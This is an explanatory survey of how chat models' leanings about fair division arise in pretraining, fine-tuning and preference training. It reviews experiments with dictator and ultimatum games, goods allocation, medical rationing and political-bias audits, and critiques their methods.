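# Where a chat model's distributive fairness leanings come from in training

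## How chat models are trained and what a distributive leaning is

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to answer people in conversation. Users ask such models to split a bonus among colleagues, rank patients for a scarce drug or judge a tax proposal. Their answers often favour equal shares in some tasks, the largest total benefit in others, and redistribution in questions about policy. A distributive leaning is a model's consistent tendency to favour one way of dividing benefits or burdens among people. A single answer is not enough to show a leaning, because the tendency has to persist when the question is repeated or reworded. It may still be limited to certain subjects, applying to questions about money but not medicine, for example.

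A chat model's distributive leaning comes from training, which has several stages, each shaped by different people, models and documents. Developers rarely set out to produce a particular leaning.

### The training sequence

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts with a network whose parameters are random and has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result, the base model, as generally not yet suited to practical use. A base model continues text, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced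 three more story assignments.

At this stage, a model could pick up a view about distribution from the text itself, which includes newspaper arguments over taxes, economics lectures, religious teaching on charity, and advice on splitting the rent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which states the values the company wants its Claude models to have, attributes Claude's default use of human concepts to the human text in its training. But the text contains every side of the arguments about distribution, so the model's leaning depends on how common each side is and which kind of writer a given prompt leads it to imitate.

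Recent base models are also trained on more than ordinary text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. They pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage that deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore been trained on assistant-style answers before post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant.

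Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers, and their fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. The set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the plain chat version of Olmo 3, has more than two million prompts, and other models wrote a large part of the answers. The team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. If the example answers split every bill evenly, the trained model learns to do the same, whether a contractor or another model wrote them. The Olmo 3 prompts are grouped under headings such as chat, mathematics, coding, safety and science. No heading covers the division of goods, so any examples of it are scattered among the other prompts.

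Next the developer collects comparisons. An annotator (a person or another model) sees two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best one. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank answers to about 33,000 prompts under instructions the researchers wrote, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The annotators' own sense of fairness can influence these choices, and so can the instructions, sometimes by accident. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their model hedged too much because they had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility. An instruction to reward balanced answers might similarly favour equal splits, even if nobody involved had a view on distribution.

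Many comparisons now involve no human judgement. Olmo 3 Instruct learned from about 260,000 pairs, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down by source. For 125,000 of them, the developers simply took a large model's answer as the better and a small model's as the worse. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 came from longer conversations. Pairs that set a large model against a small one transmit whatever differs between the two, including any difference in how they divide things.

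In the classic recipe, the developer then trains a reward model on the comparisons to predict which answer annotators would choose. The reward model is used to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it has to extrapolate. If few comparisons involved dividing something, the score for an equal split will depend on what other answers it resembles, perhaps polite or cautious ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a choice between two answers may not show how strongly the annotator preferred one, and that models used as judges may pass on their own biases.

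Preference optimisation uses the reward model's scores to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. Because of this penalty, when the reward model scores two divisions alike, training does little to change which one the model already favoured. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a shortcut that trains the model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

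Not every developer follows this order. Ettinger and colleagues add a final stage of reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics and code. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning entirely. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, companies also repeat the cycle with new comparisons and updated reward models, so the stages can be hard to separate in a commercial product.

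A constitution is a written set of principles that influences a chat model through the example answers and comparisons used in training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used roughly ten principles. They had a model answer a harmful request, criticise its answer using a principle, and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers, and a model chose between them using a principle. Those choices trained the reward model for harmlessness, while human ratings still supplied the data on helpfulness.

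In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer document that explains its reasons. Claude uses that document to generate conversations, answers and rankings for training later models. A view about distribution could enter training through the wording or through the judging model's interpretation of it. If the principle is to choose "the fairer answer", the result depends almost entirely on how the judging model interprets "fairer".

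### Equality, efficiency, maximin and their rivals

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a division fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* begins with strict equality, the view that everyone should have the same level of material goods. For a one-off division, that means an equal split.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the division whose worst-off recipient gets the most. It resembles John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, but Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for dividing bonuses.

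Efficiency here means the total benefit to all recipients, however it is divided. Economists also use the word for Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A utilitarian would add up well-being, which is different from adding up money if a pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

Now take three recipients and three possible divisions.

| Division | Total | Smallest share | Gini coefficient | Chosen under |
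|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 10 | 0 | Equality |
| Y = (24, 14, 9) | 47 | 9 | about 0.21 | Efficiency |
| Z = (20, 12, 11) | 43 | 11 | about 0.14 | Maximin |

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a division is. It is the sum of the gaps between every pair of recipients' shares, divided by the number of recipients times the total they receive. For Y the gaps are 10, 15 and 5, which gives 30 / (3 × 47), or about 0.21. For Z they are 8, 9 and 1, which gives 18 / (3 × 43), or about 0.14. The coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal, and with three recipients it reaches its maximum of two thirds when one person gets everything.

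Z gives every recipient more than X does, which illustrates the most common objection to strict equality, that everyone could be better off with some inequality. Going from Z to Y adds 4 to the total but takes 2 from the worst-off person, so a chooser who cares about totals would prefer Y and one who cares about the worst-off would prefer Z.

However, a choice of Z does not establish the motive, because someone with no special concern for the worst-off might pick it as a compromise between a large total and small gaps. Economists had the same difficulty with human subjects. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, designed one-shot choices to compare efficiency and maximin with inequality aversion, the willingness to give up some payoff to reduce the gap between oneself and others. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt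 (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, disputed their conclusions about inequality aversion. To tell the motives apart, an experimenter needs many sets of options in which the rules conflict in different ways.

Other principles depend on facts that the table leaves out. One is priority to need, which directs goods to whoever lacks them most. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026) traces this idea to Karl Marx. Priority to need differs from maximin because it depends on the recipients' condition before the division. It favours Z if the third person is the sickest and Y if the first person is.

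Desert, in the sense of reward for effort, means that people's shares should depend on how much they worked. Suppose the three worked five, three and two hours, or 50%, 30% and 20% of the total. Y gives them about 51%, 30% and 19% of the payout, so both desert and efficiency favor Y.

Under entitlement, the fairness of a distribution depends on how people came to hold what they have. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka cite Robert Nozick, for whom any distribution that results from free exchange between consenting parties is just. If the three had a binding agreement to share equally, entitlement would support X until all of them agreed to change it.

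### What a distributive leaning is not

A general left-right position covers many issues, so a model can score as left-wing because of its answers on immigration or abortion without favouring any particular division of money. This matters because most experiments that deliberately change a model's views concern politics in general. Even answers to purely economic questions are hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rival theories of justice sometimes recommend the same policy, and that an economic recommendation combines a belief about effects with a moral principle. A model's support for a higher minimum wage may reflect a concern for the worst-off, or only a learned belief that the policy eliminates few jobs.

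Avoiding discrimination between groups is also a separate matter. It requires that traits such as race or gender not decide who gets what. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a healthcare algorithm that used past costs as a stand-in for need and so favoured white patients over Black patients. Removing that kind of bias can still leave a very unequal distribution. A lottery for the places in Y discriminates against nobody, but one winner still gets 24 while another gets 9. Developers train directly against discrimination. The sample instruction that Bai and colleagues print has the model look for racist and sexist content, among other harms, but does not mention unequal shares. Such training may reduce bias between groups without changing how the model chooses among X, Y and Z.

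When the chooser's own money is at stake, the choice also involves generosity. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* cites two meta-analyses in which people gave away 28 to 30% on average. Self-interest explains much of this result, so few would take it to show what people believe is fair. The same entry notes that an even split can also be disputed as the standard of fairness. A chat model's gifts are even harder to interpret because it has no money to lose. If it gives away half, it may be following equality or imitating a kind person, but equality can't explain a gift of 80%. Asking the model to divide money among other people, as in the three-person example, avoids this ambiguity.

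### Rival explanations and what each predicts

If the leanings come from the pretraining text, base models should already have them, and chat models that different companies build on the same base should have similar leanings. Base models are awkward to test because they may respond to a question with more questions, so researchers have to write the division as a passage for the model to continue, and try several passages. Instruction data in midtraining also make the results harder to interpret, so the cleanest test uses a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before that stage. Ettinger and colleagues released such checkpoints for Olmo 3.

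If the leaning comes from the example answers, it should show up after supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training. It should also depend on who wrote the answers, so replacing the contractors' answers with GPT-4.1's should move the model towards GPT-4.1's leaning.

If the leaning comes from ratings, it should appear or grow sharply with preference optimisation, and it should change when different annotators rate the same answers. A more direct test is whether the reward model gives a higher score to the answer with the favoured division when two answers are alike in length, tone and quality of argument. DPO has no separate reward model, so the evidence has to come from the preference pairs and from comparing the model before and after DPO.

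The hypothesis that the leaning comes from written principles is the easiest to test by experiment. If it is right, changing the text should change the leaning when the base model, prompts and judging model stay the same. Bai and colleagues wanted a method that lets developers alter the objective without collecting new human labels, which also makes this experiment cheaper. If the leaning stays the same under new wording but changes when a different model judges the responses, the judging model is the more likely source.

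The explanations can also all be true. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". In that view, pretraining supplies several ways of dividing things, and later training selects which one the assistant uses. The base model would then produce equal splits under some prompts and splits that maximize the total under others, with no clear leaning on average, and post-training would reduce that variation. A researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that post-training had created the leaning, when it had only selected one the base model already showed under some prompts.

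Comparing checkpoints can also mislead when the same model helps produce the data for two training stages. GPT-4.1 wrote example answers for Olmo 3 Instruct and judged many of its preference pairs. If GPT-4.1 favours equal splits, the tuned model might already favour them by the end of fine-tuning. Preference optimisation would then show little further change, even though its data pushed in the same direction. Separating the effects of the two stages would take a second training run with a different judge and a third with a different writer.

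## Allocation experiments on chat models

Economists often study fairness by giving volunteers a sum of money and recording how they divide it. Researchers now run the same experiments on chat models, and others in which the model divides goods, work or medical care among other people. Many models offer half the money in a two-person game, but models of the same generation tend to favour a high total over equal shares when they divide goods among a group. Any account of how training produces distributive leanings has to explain both patterns. Most of the models below came out in 2024 and 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.6-Terra, in 2026.

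### Splitting a sum between two players

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested ten open-weight models on a version of the dictator game in which the second player can refuse the offer. A refusal leaves the whole pot with the first player, so a purely self-interested first player would offer nothing.

When the prompt addressed the model directly as a player, OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 offered about half the pot, and Llama 4 Scout about 46%. Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little, and Gemma 3 offered nothing. The size of the pot made almost no difference. The more generous models offered far more than the human average of 28 to 30%.

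The models' explanations suggest that some of them misread the game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was partly that people usually accept such offers, and Gemma 3's relied on the other player taking something over nothing. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but it is irrelevant here because the first player does at least as well after a refusal. An even split in this experiment may therefore be an answer recalled from the ultimatum game.

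To measure the models' inequality aversion, Cook and colleagues used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Here U is the player's utility, x is the player's own payoff, and y is the other person's. The weight on the gap between the two payoffs is α when the player has less than the other person and β when the player has more.

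Suppose the sum is 10 and the player keeps x, which is at least 5. The other player gets 10 − x, so the gap is 2x − 10 and the player's utility is (1 − 2β)x + 10β. If β is below 0.5, utility rises as x increases, so the player keeps all 10. If β is above 0.5, utility falls as x increases, so the player splits the sum evenly. Giving away more than half never helps, because it lowers the player's payoff and creates a gap in the other player's favor.

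| Player keeps | U if β = 0.3 | U if β = 0.6 | U if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | −20 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | −10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A player with β = 0.6 and one with β = 3 both choose 5, so the even split shows only that β is at least 0.5. Measuring how strong the aversion is requires choices that vary how much a player gives up for equality. Suppose the options are 5 each, or 8 for the player and 4 for the other person. These are equally good at β = 0.75, so the player with β = 0.6 takes the 8 and the player with β = 3 takes the even split.

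Cook and colleagues nevertheless report estimates well above 0.5, except for Maverick. In the usual notation (they swap the two letters), β ranges from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, but is only about 0.2 for Maverick. They could not estimate the parameters for Gemma 3 because it never varied its answer. For humans, they quote averages of 0.42 for one parameter and 0.49 for the other, from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi.

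These figures come from adding random noise of size λ to the formula, so that better options are more likely but not certain, and fitting α, β and λ to the spread of offers. But the predicted offers depend only on two ratios, (2β − 1)/λ and (2α + 1)/λ, so they cannot determine all three values. For Phi 4, the published values of β ≈ 1.48, α ≈ 1.82 and λ ≈ 0.31 predict the same offers as β ≈ 0.81, α ≈ 0.24 and λ = 0.1. The finding that models are more averse to inequality than people is also almost automatic, because any model whose most frequent offer is an even split must have a β above 0.5, which already exceeds a human average that includes people who give nothing. The data do establish that several of these models split evenly more consistently than people do.

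How much some models offer depends on how the prompt describes the game. Cook and colleagues asked models both to play the game and to advise the player who makes the offer. Llama 4 Scout offered about 46% as a player but recommended about 1% as an adviser. The two Mistral Small models recommended offers near zero as advisers, but offered around half when the prompt described the game in the third person and then assigned them the player's role. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 changed little.

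A larger change of wording had a larger effect. In one version, a currency trader decides what discount to offer an institutional buyer, and a refusal again leaves the trader with the full value. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount, and models generally moved towards the self-interested answer as the prompts became more anonymous and technical. Cook and colleagues read the models' reasoning and concluded that the disguise worked partly by making the models draw less on the academic literature about these games. The disguise also changes what is customary, since few people expect a trader to split the value equally with an institutional buyer.

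Assigning personas had much less effect. Descriptions of 60 fictional people explained only a few per cent of the variation in offers for six of the seven models tested, though they explained about two thirds for Gemma 3.

The researchers could also change offers without rewording the game. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Adding a multiple of this difference, called a control vector, while the model played the dictator game moved its offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. At extreme settings even Gemma 3 made equal offers. So a model that never shares by default can still produce an even split, which makes the default look more like a selection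 among available behaviours than a limit on them. The experiment does not reveal which stage of training set the default. (Later experiments on the internal features behind such giving belong with the other interventions.)

### Offers the other side can refuse

In the ultimatum game, a generous offer can be prudent because the other player may reject a low one, leaving both with nothing. Human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, and their most common offer is half. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave six models sums from $10 to $10,000 to divide, with 50 runs for each combination of model, sum and type of player. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept from someone else.

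| Model | Released | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | December 2023 | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | September 2024 | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | January 2025 | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The models' average offers range from far below the human figure to far above it, and newer models tend to offer less. The sample is only six models from five developers, so that trend might easily reflect size or reasoning ability rather than release date.

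Inequality aversion explains these offers poorly. A player who dislikes having less than the other should turn down low offers. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, someone whose lowest acceptable share is s has an aversion to having less of α = s/(1 − 2s), so Llama 3.3's minimum of 10% corresponds to an α of only 0.125. Yet the same model offers 44% on average. Its offers reflect either a prediction that opponents are much choosier than it is or a rule that has little to do with its own payoff. The models' stated reasons favour the first explanation. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 so that the other side would be sure to accept. Avoiding refusal this way is very expensive, and Araujo and Uhlig calculated that all six models gave up a large part of what their side could have earned in at least some conditions.

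The size of the sum also affected offers here, unlike in the dictator experiment. Each tenfold increase lowered the average offer by about 13 percentage points for Llama 3.2, 9 for Llama 3.3 and 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. It raised Gemma 3's by 6 and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. One possible reason offers usually fell is that a model reasoning about refusal would predict that people are less likely to reject 10% of $10,000 than 10% of $10.

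Role had the largest effect on Llama 3.3, which gave away about 92% when playing for itself against another AI system but recommended giving about 20% when advising a human. A single average per model hides nearly all of this variation, most of which Araujo and Uhlig could predict in four of the six models from the sum and the identities of both players.

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that offers above half are "likely due to RLHF safety training" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model method described earlier). This is a conjecture, because they tested no base models. All six models had gone through post-training, yet their average offers differ by 60 points, so post-training does not always make a model generous. The models also differ in size, developer, pretraining text and release date, and any of these differences might explain the gap between Llama 3.2 and GPT-5 mini.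 Araujo and Uhlig also mention human text in the training data as a possible source of human-like offers. Choosing between these explanations would require the checkpoint comparisons described earlier.

### Dividing goods among several people

When a model divides things among other people, it has no payoff of its own, but the task is difficult because people value the same goods differently. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest allocation in ten small problems from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe gave to people in 2007. In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money.

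| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person takes the good with their own number, they get 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. The total is then 135, which is 5 short of the maximum of 140. Reaching the maximum means giving the third person two goods and leaving the first with at most the money. Of the human respondents, 55% proposed the equal outcome. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did.

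The models chose equal outcomes just as rarely in problems without money. In one problem with a single perfectly equal allocation, 33% of people chose it, compared with 1 in 100 answers from GPT-4o and none from the other models. The models more often chose allocations that were envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own, or Pareto efficient. When Hosseini and Khanna changed two of the problems to make the unequal allocations much more unequal, the models still did not choose the equal one.

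Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, ran a similar but much larger test, with thousands of randomly generated problems involving up to ten people. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to allocate the goods fairly, without defining fairness. Their allocations achieved 92 to 94% of the highest possible total value.

The fairness measure was EF1, a relaxed version of envy-freeness. An allocation passes if anyone who envies another person would stop once some single good was removed from that person's bundle. The score is how close an allocation comes to passing, and the models averaged 35%, 36% and 17% respectively. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's utilities always passes, and it reached 86% of the highest total value. The models therefore gave up a lot of fairness for a modest gain in total value.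 As people differed more in how highly they valued goods overall, the models' fairness scores fell while their totals stayed high.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models, including GPT-5-High and Claude Opus 4.1, hand out a long series of questions, one at a time, to twelve smaller language models of differing ability. The benchmark counts each question as a benefit to the model that receives it, like a work opportunity. It measures equality as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient gets, and efficiency as correct answers relative to cost.

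Every model distributed the tasks less equally than random assignment, which scored 0.82 on equality. The most equal model, Kimi K2, scored 0.64, and GPT-5-High scored 0.42. Shi and colleagues describe this as a strong utilitarian orientation, but the efficiency scores make that description doubtful. A simple rule that sends each task to one of the best performers so far scored 122 on efficiency, while the best model scored 69 and GPT-5-High 44. Many of the allocators relied too heavily on the initial ability ratings and too little on later results, so some of the inequality did not improve efficiency. It is also unclear whether a model would consider a language model deprived if it answered fewer maths questions.

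The models' choices were easy to shift here too. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence rationale lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal distributions, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised the equality score by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered efficiency.

### Why the two patterns can coexist

Part of the apparent clash arises because the total is fixed in a dictator game but not in a division of goods. Splitting money 5 and 5 gives the same total as 10 and 0, whereas a more equal division of goods usually lowers their total value to the recipients. A model that maximized the total and used equality only to break ties would split money evenly and still leave large gaps between people who value the goods differently.

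That account fails for at least two models, because Hosseini and Khanna got very different answers when they changed the form of the task. Given four or five finished allocations and asked to pick the fairest, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Both kept choosing it when other options offered a higher total. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B almost never chose it, and Gemini usually took the allocation with the highest total.

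GPT-4o and Claude, then, probably missed the equal allocations in the earlier test because they had trouble finding them. A model can maximise the total by taking one good at a time and giving it to whoever values it most, but to equalise outcomes it has to search through combinations. A typical problem in Cookson and colleagues' test had five people and fifteen goods, which allows about 30 billion allocations, and the prompt told the models to answer without any reasoning. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models' explanations often described giving goods one by one to people who valued them highly, and contained errors in comparing numbers. Even when the prompt told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o succeeded only about 17% of the time and the others did worse.

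Difficulty does not fully explain Cookson and colleagues' results. They also gave the models the EF1 condition as a bare mathematical problem, with no mention of fairness or goods. GPT-4o's and Gemini's fairness scores then held steady as the conflict with total value grew, which they had not done when the prompt defined EF1 as a form of fairness. Both models could evidently do better than they did when asked for a fair division. Claude favoured total value under both prompts.

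Stated preferences probably matter too, although none of these experiments isolates their effect. A dictator game gives no information about who needs or wants the money more, so half is the obvious amount to give. A table of valuations provides a reason to treat people differently. Some results hint that models still fall back on dividing equally whatever is easiest to count. When there were exactly as many goods as people, the models in Cookson and colleagues' test were more likely to give everyone the same number of items, even when this lowered total value. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's problems, people had received unequal goods and an unequal division of the money would have compensated for the difference, but all the models except GPT-4o divided the money equally.

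The model's role is harder to interpret because it changes whose interests count. A dictator has a stake in the outcome, an adviser serves one side, and a planner is supposed to be impartial. When Hosseini and Khanna made the model one of the recipients in some problems, its answers were self-serving in some cases and self-sacrificing in others. Human answers to the corresponding problems did not change significantly.

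Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put models in the position of someone who has already received a share. Each model answered the same questions as 150 people, and most of the questions involved four pirates dividing ten items. The model had to say whether its own bundle was acceptable or whether it would swap. The researchers compared seven models in detail, including GPT-5.6-Terra.

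The models accepted fewer bundles than people did. In a set of bundles that met common fairness standards, people who could see only their own bundle accepted 80%, and those who could see everyone's accepted 86%. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% and 19% in the same two conditions. Nearly all models accepted envy-free allocations, but the more advanced ones rejected most of the weaker compromises that people accepted about half the time.

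When the models knew the other pirates' valuations, every model made more than 80% of the swaps that would leave neither side worse off, while people made fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped someone else at their own expense, though a substantial number of people did. These results contrast with those of models that give away half of a pot. Much of the difference seems to come from what the models are asked. In three models whose reasoning Han and colleagues examined, asking about a swap mostly led the model to reason about its own payoff, while asking whether a share was acceptable led it to compare the share with a fair standard.

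### Medical care

Medical cases add need and responsibility, which the money games leave out. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 208 short cases about rare diseases. Each case offered two medically defensible actions that served different ethical values, and the model had to answer with a single letter. When one action represented justice, the models chose it 57 to 70% of the time, a higher rate than for patient benefit, autonomy or avoiding harm when those were options. Within justice, they mostly chose actions that the researchers had labelled "equality", and much less often those that gave priority to need.

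Zhao and colleagues define equality by asking whether very expensive therapies are justifiable when they take up a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Someone who wanted the greatest total health benefit would often refuse such a therapy too, so the result can't distinguish a preference for equality from one for efficiency. The study has no human comparison, and GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, drafted the cases.

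The setting may also have strongly influenced the models' choices. A committee made the decision in most of the cases, and in almost all of the justice cases. The value the models chose was strongly associated with who made the decision, but not with which model answered. The odds that OpenAI's closed models would choose autonomy were nearly six times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did. Hospital committees are supposed to think about budgets, so the models may only have been giving the answer expected of a committee.

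A single kidney can't be split, so treating patients equally means giving them an equal chance of receiving it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gives models a choice between a patient who smokes, one who doesn't, and a random draw. It separately asks whether the smoker is responsible for the smoking and for the kidney failure, and whether it would be unfair for the doctor to decide on that basis. A companion case about lung cancer varies whether the patient stopped smoking after the diagnosis. Asking about responsibility separately from the allocation is useful because a model might judge the smoker responsible and still prefer the draw. That judgment then wouldn't affect who gets the kidney, and a test that recorded only the allocation would miss it.

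*Same Facts, Different Updates* found that the way a test is run can affect how models allocate medical resources. Models assigned two patients their chances of receiving a resource, then repeated the task with one extra sentence about the patients. Their response to the new fact varied with whether they could see their first answer. A model's apparent sensitivity to need may therefore depend partly on whether its earlier answer is visible.

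### Is "egalitarian" a fair summary?

The same chat model can look egalitarian in one experiment and the opposite in another. Gemma 3 27B kept everything in the dictator game, but it offered another AI system half of $10 in the ultimatum game and found just 4% of the pirate bundles acceptable when it could see only its own bundle. GPT-4o almost never constructed an equal outcome, but it usually picked one from a menu. Models from the GPT-5 family made the smallest ultimatum offers and distributed tasks less equally than chance would, but like the other models, they favoured what Zhao and colleagues call equality in medical cases.

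Many chat models from 2024 and 2025 divide money equally when the total is fixed, the prompt resembles a familiar fairness problem and nothing distinguishes the recipients. The best evidence that any of them values equality for its own sake is that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose equal outcomes over options with a higher total value. There is much less evidence for newer models, since Han and colleagues tested only how GPT-5.6-Terra judges and trades its own share, not how it divides things among others.

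An explanation based on training has to account for differences between chat models as well as what they share. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick come from the same developer and the same release, but Cook and colleagues found that one usually gave away nearly half the pot while the other gave much less. They suspect that the difference in size is the cause. If fairness leanings came only from the kind of text or human feedback that all chat models receive, the two should behave alike.

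## Political-bias audits and questions about economic policy

Much of the evidence that chat models favour redistribution comes from political-bias audits, which infer a model's political position from its answers to policy questions or from other text it writes. Nearly all these audits find that models lean left, but a left-wing score is weak evidence of a distributive leaning unless the model's answers on economic policy are also left-wing.

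### How answers become a score

The most widely used audit is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. The model picks one of four answers, from strongly agree to strongly disagree. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, scored the answers +2, +1, −1 and −2, reversed the sign for left-leaning statements, and averaged the results. A score of −2 is the furthest left possible.

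They coded 35 of the statements as social, 21 as economic and six as neither. Only about five of the economic statements are directly about who should get what: whether the rich pay too much tax, whether people who can pay should get better medical care, whether those who refuse work should lose society's support, whether charity is better than social security, and whether "from each according to his ability, to each according to his need" is a good idea. Other economic statements deal with inflation, bottled water and subsidies for museums. The five appeal to different principles, such as need in the slogan and desert in the statement on refusing work, but none is about whether everyone should have the same amount.

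The wording of the statements also affects the score. A model that agreed with every statement would score (36 − 20)/62, or about +0.26, because 36 statements lean right and only 20 lean left. On the economic statements alone, it would score (11 − 10)/21, or about +0.05. Almost all of the imbalance is in the social statements, so a separate economic score would be less affected by it.

Other audits borrow questions from opinion polls, so that a model's answers can be compared with those of voters. *Necessary for What?* (2026) lists questions on economic inequality from a US survey by the Pew Research Center. Some are about how much responsibility the federal government or the wealthy should bear for reducing inequality. Others are about causes, such as how much the tax system or people's life choices contribute to inequality. Someone could blame the tax system without wanting to change it.

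Auditors often compare a model with voters using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match another. Suppose 60% of Democrats call inequality a top priority, 30% call it a lesser one and 10% call it no priority, while the Republican shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. The model always answers "top priority". Matching the Democrats to the model means moving 30% of them one step and 10% two steps. The average move is 0.5 steps out of a possible 2, so the distance is 0.25. For Republicans the distance is 0.6, so the model counts as closer to Democrats, even though it is more one-sided than they are. Counting the questions on which a model is closer to Democrats therefore shows the direction of its lean better than the strength.

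Some audits have the model write instead. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), chat models drafted policy recommendations, and GPT-4o mini labelled the views in them as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Left-leaning views predominated in every chat model's recommendations.

### Economic answers on their own

When audits report economic and social results separately, models usually lean the same way on both, but the economic lean can be weaker. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) scored open-ended answers from eight models by which arguments they included, which they put first and which they developed most. All eight models leaned economically left and socially libertarian on all three measures. They leaned further on social questions than on economic ones when judged by which arguments came first.

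A lean can also be an artefact of the answer format, for example if a model tends to choose the first option. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) averaged Political Compass answers over 300 variations of the format so that such effects would cancel out. The larger tuned models still mostly scored as left-libertarian. A score near the centre usually meant the model had not responded reliably to the statements, so it was not evidence of moderate views.

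However, economic and social answers are hard to treat as independent evidence. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) tested seven models by having them answer as characters with different combinations of views. All seven matched characters who were left-wing and progressive, or right-wing and traditional, more closely than those who mixed the two, such as a religious traditionalist with left-wing economics. The difference was 6 to 13 percentage points. A model may therefore give left-wing economic answers because they usually accompany progressive social views, without any particular concern for how wealth is divided.

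Forcing a choice can also create an apparent opinion. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) let models respond freely to 105 economic and social statements and counted avoidance separately from agreement. They concluded that ordinary chat models often avoided taking a position. A questionnaire with four options would have recorded each evasion as a view. They tested only GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model, so the finding may not hold for current models.

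### Inequality against growth

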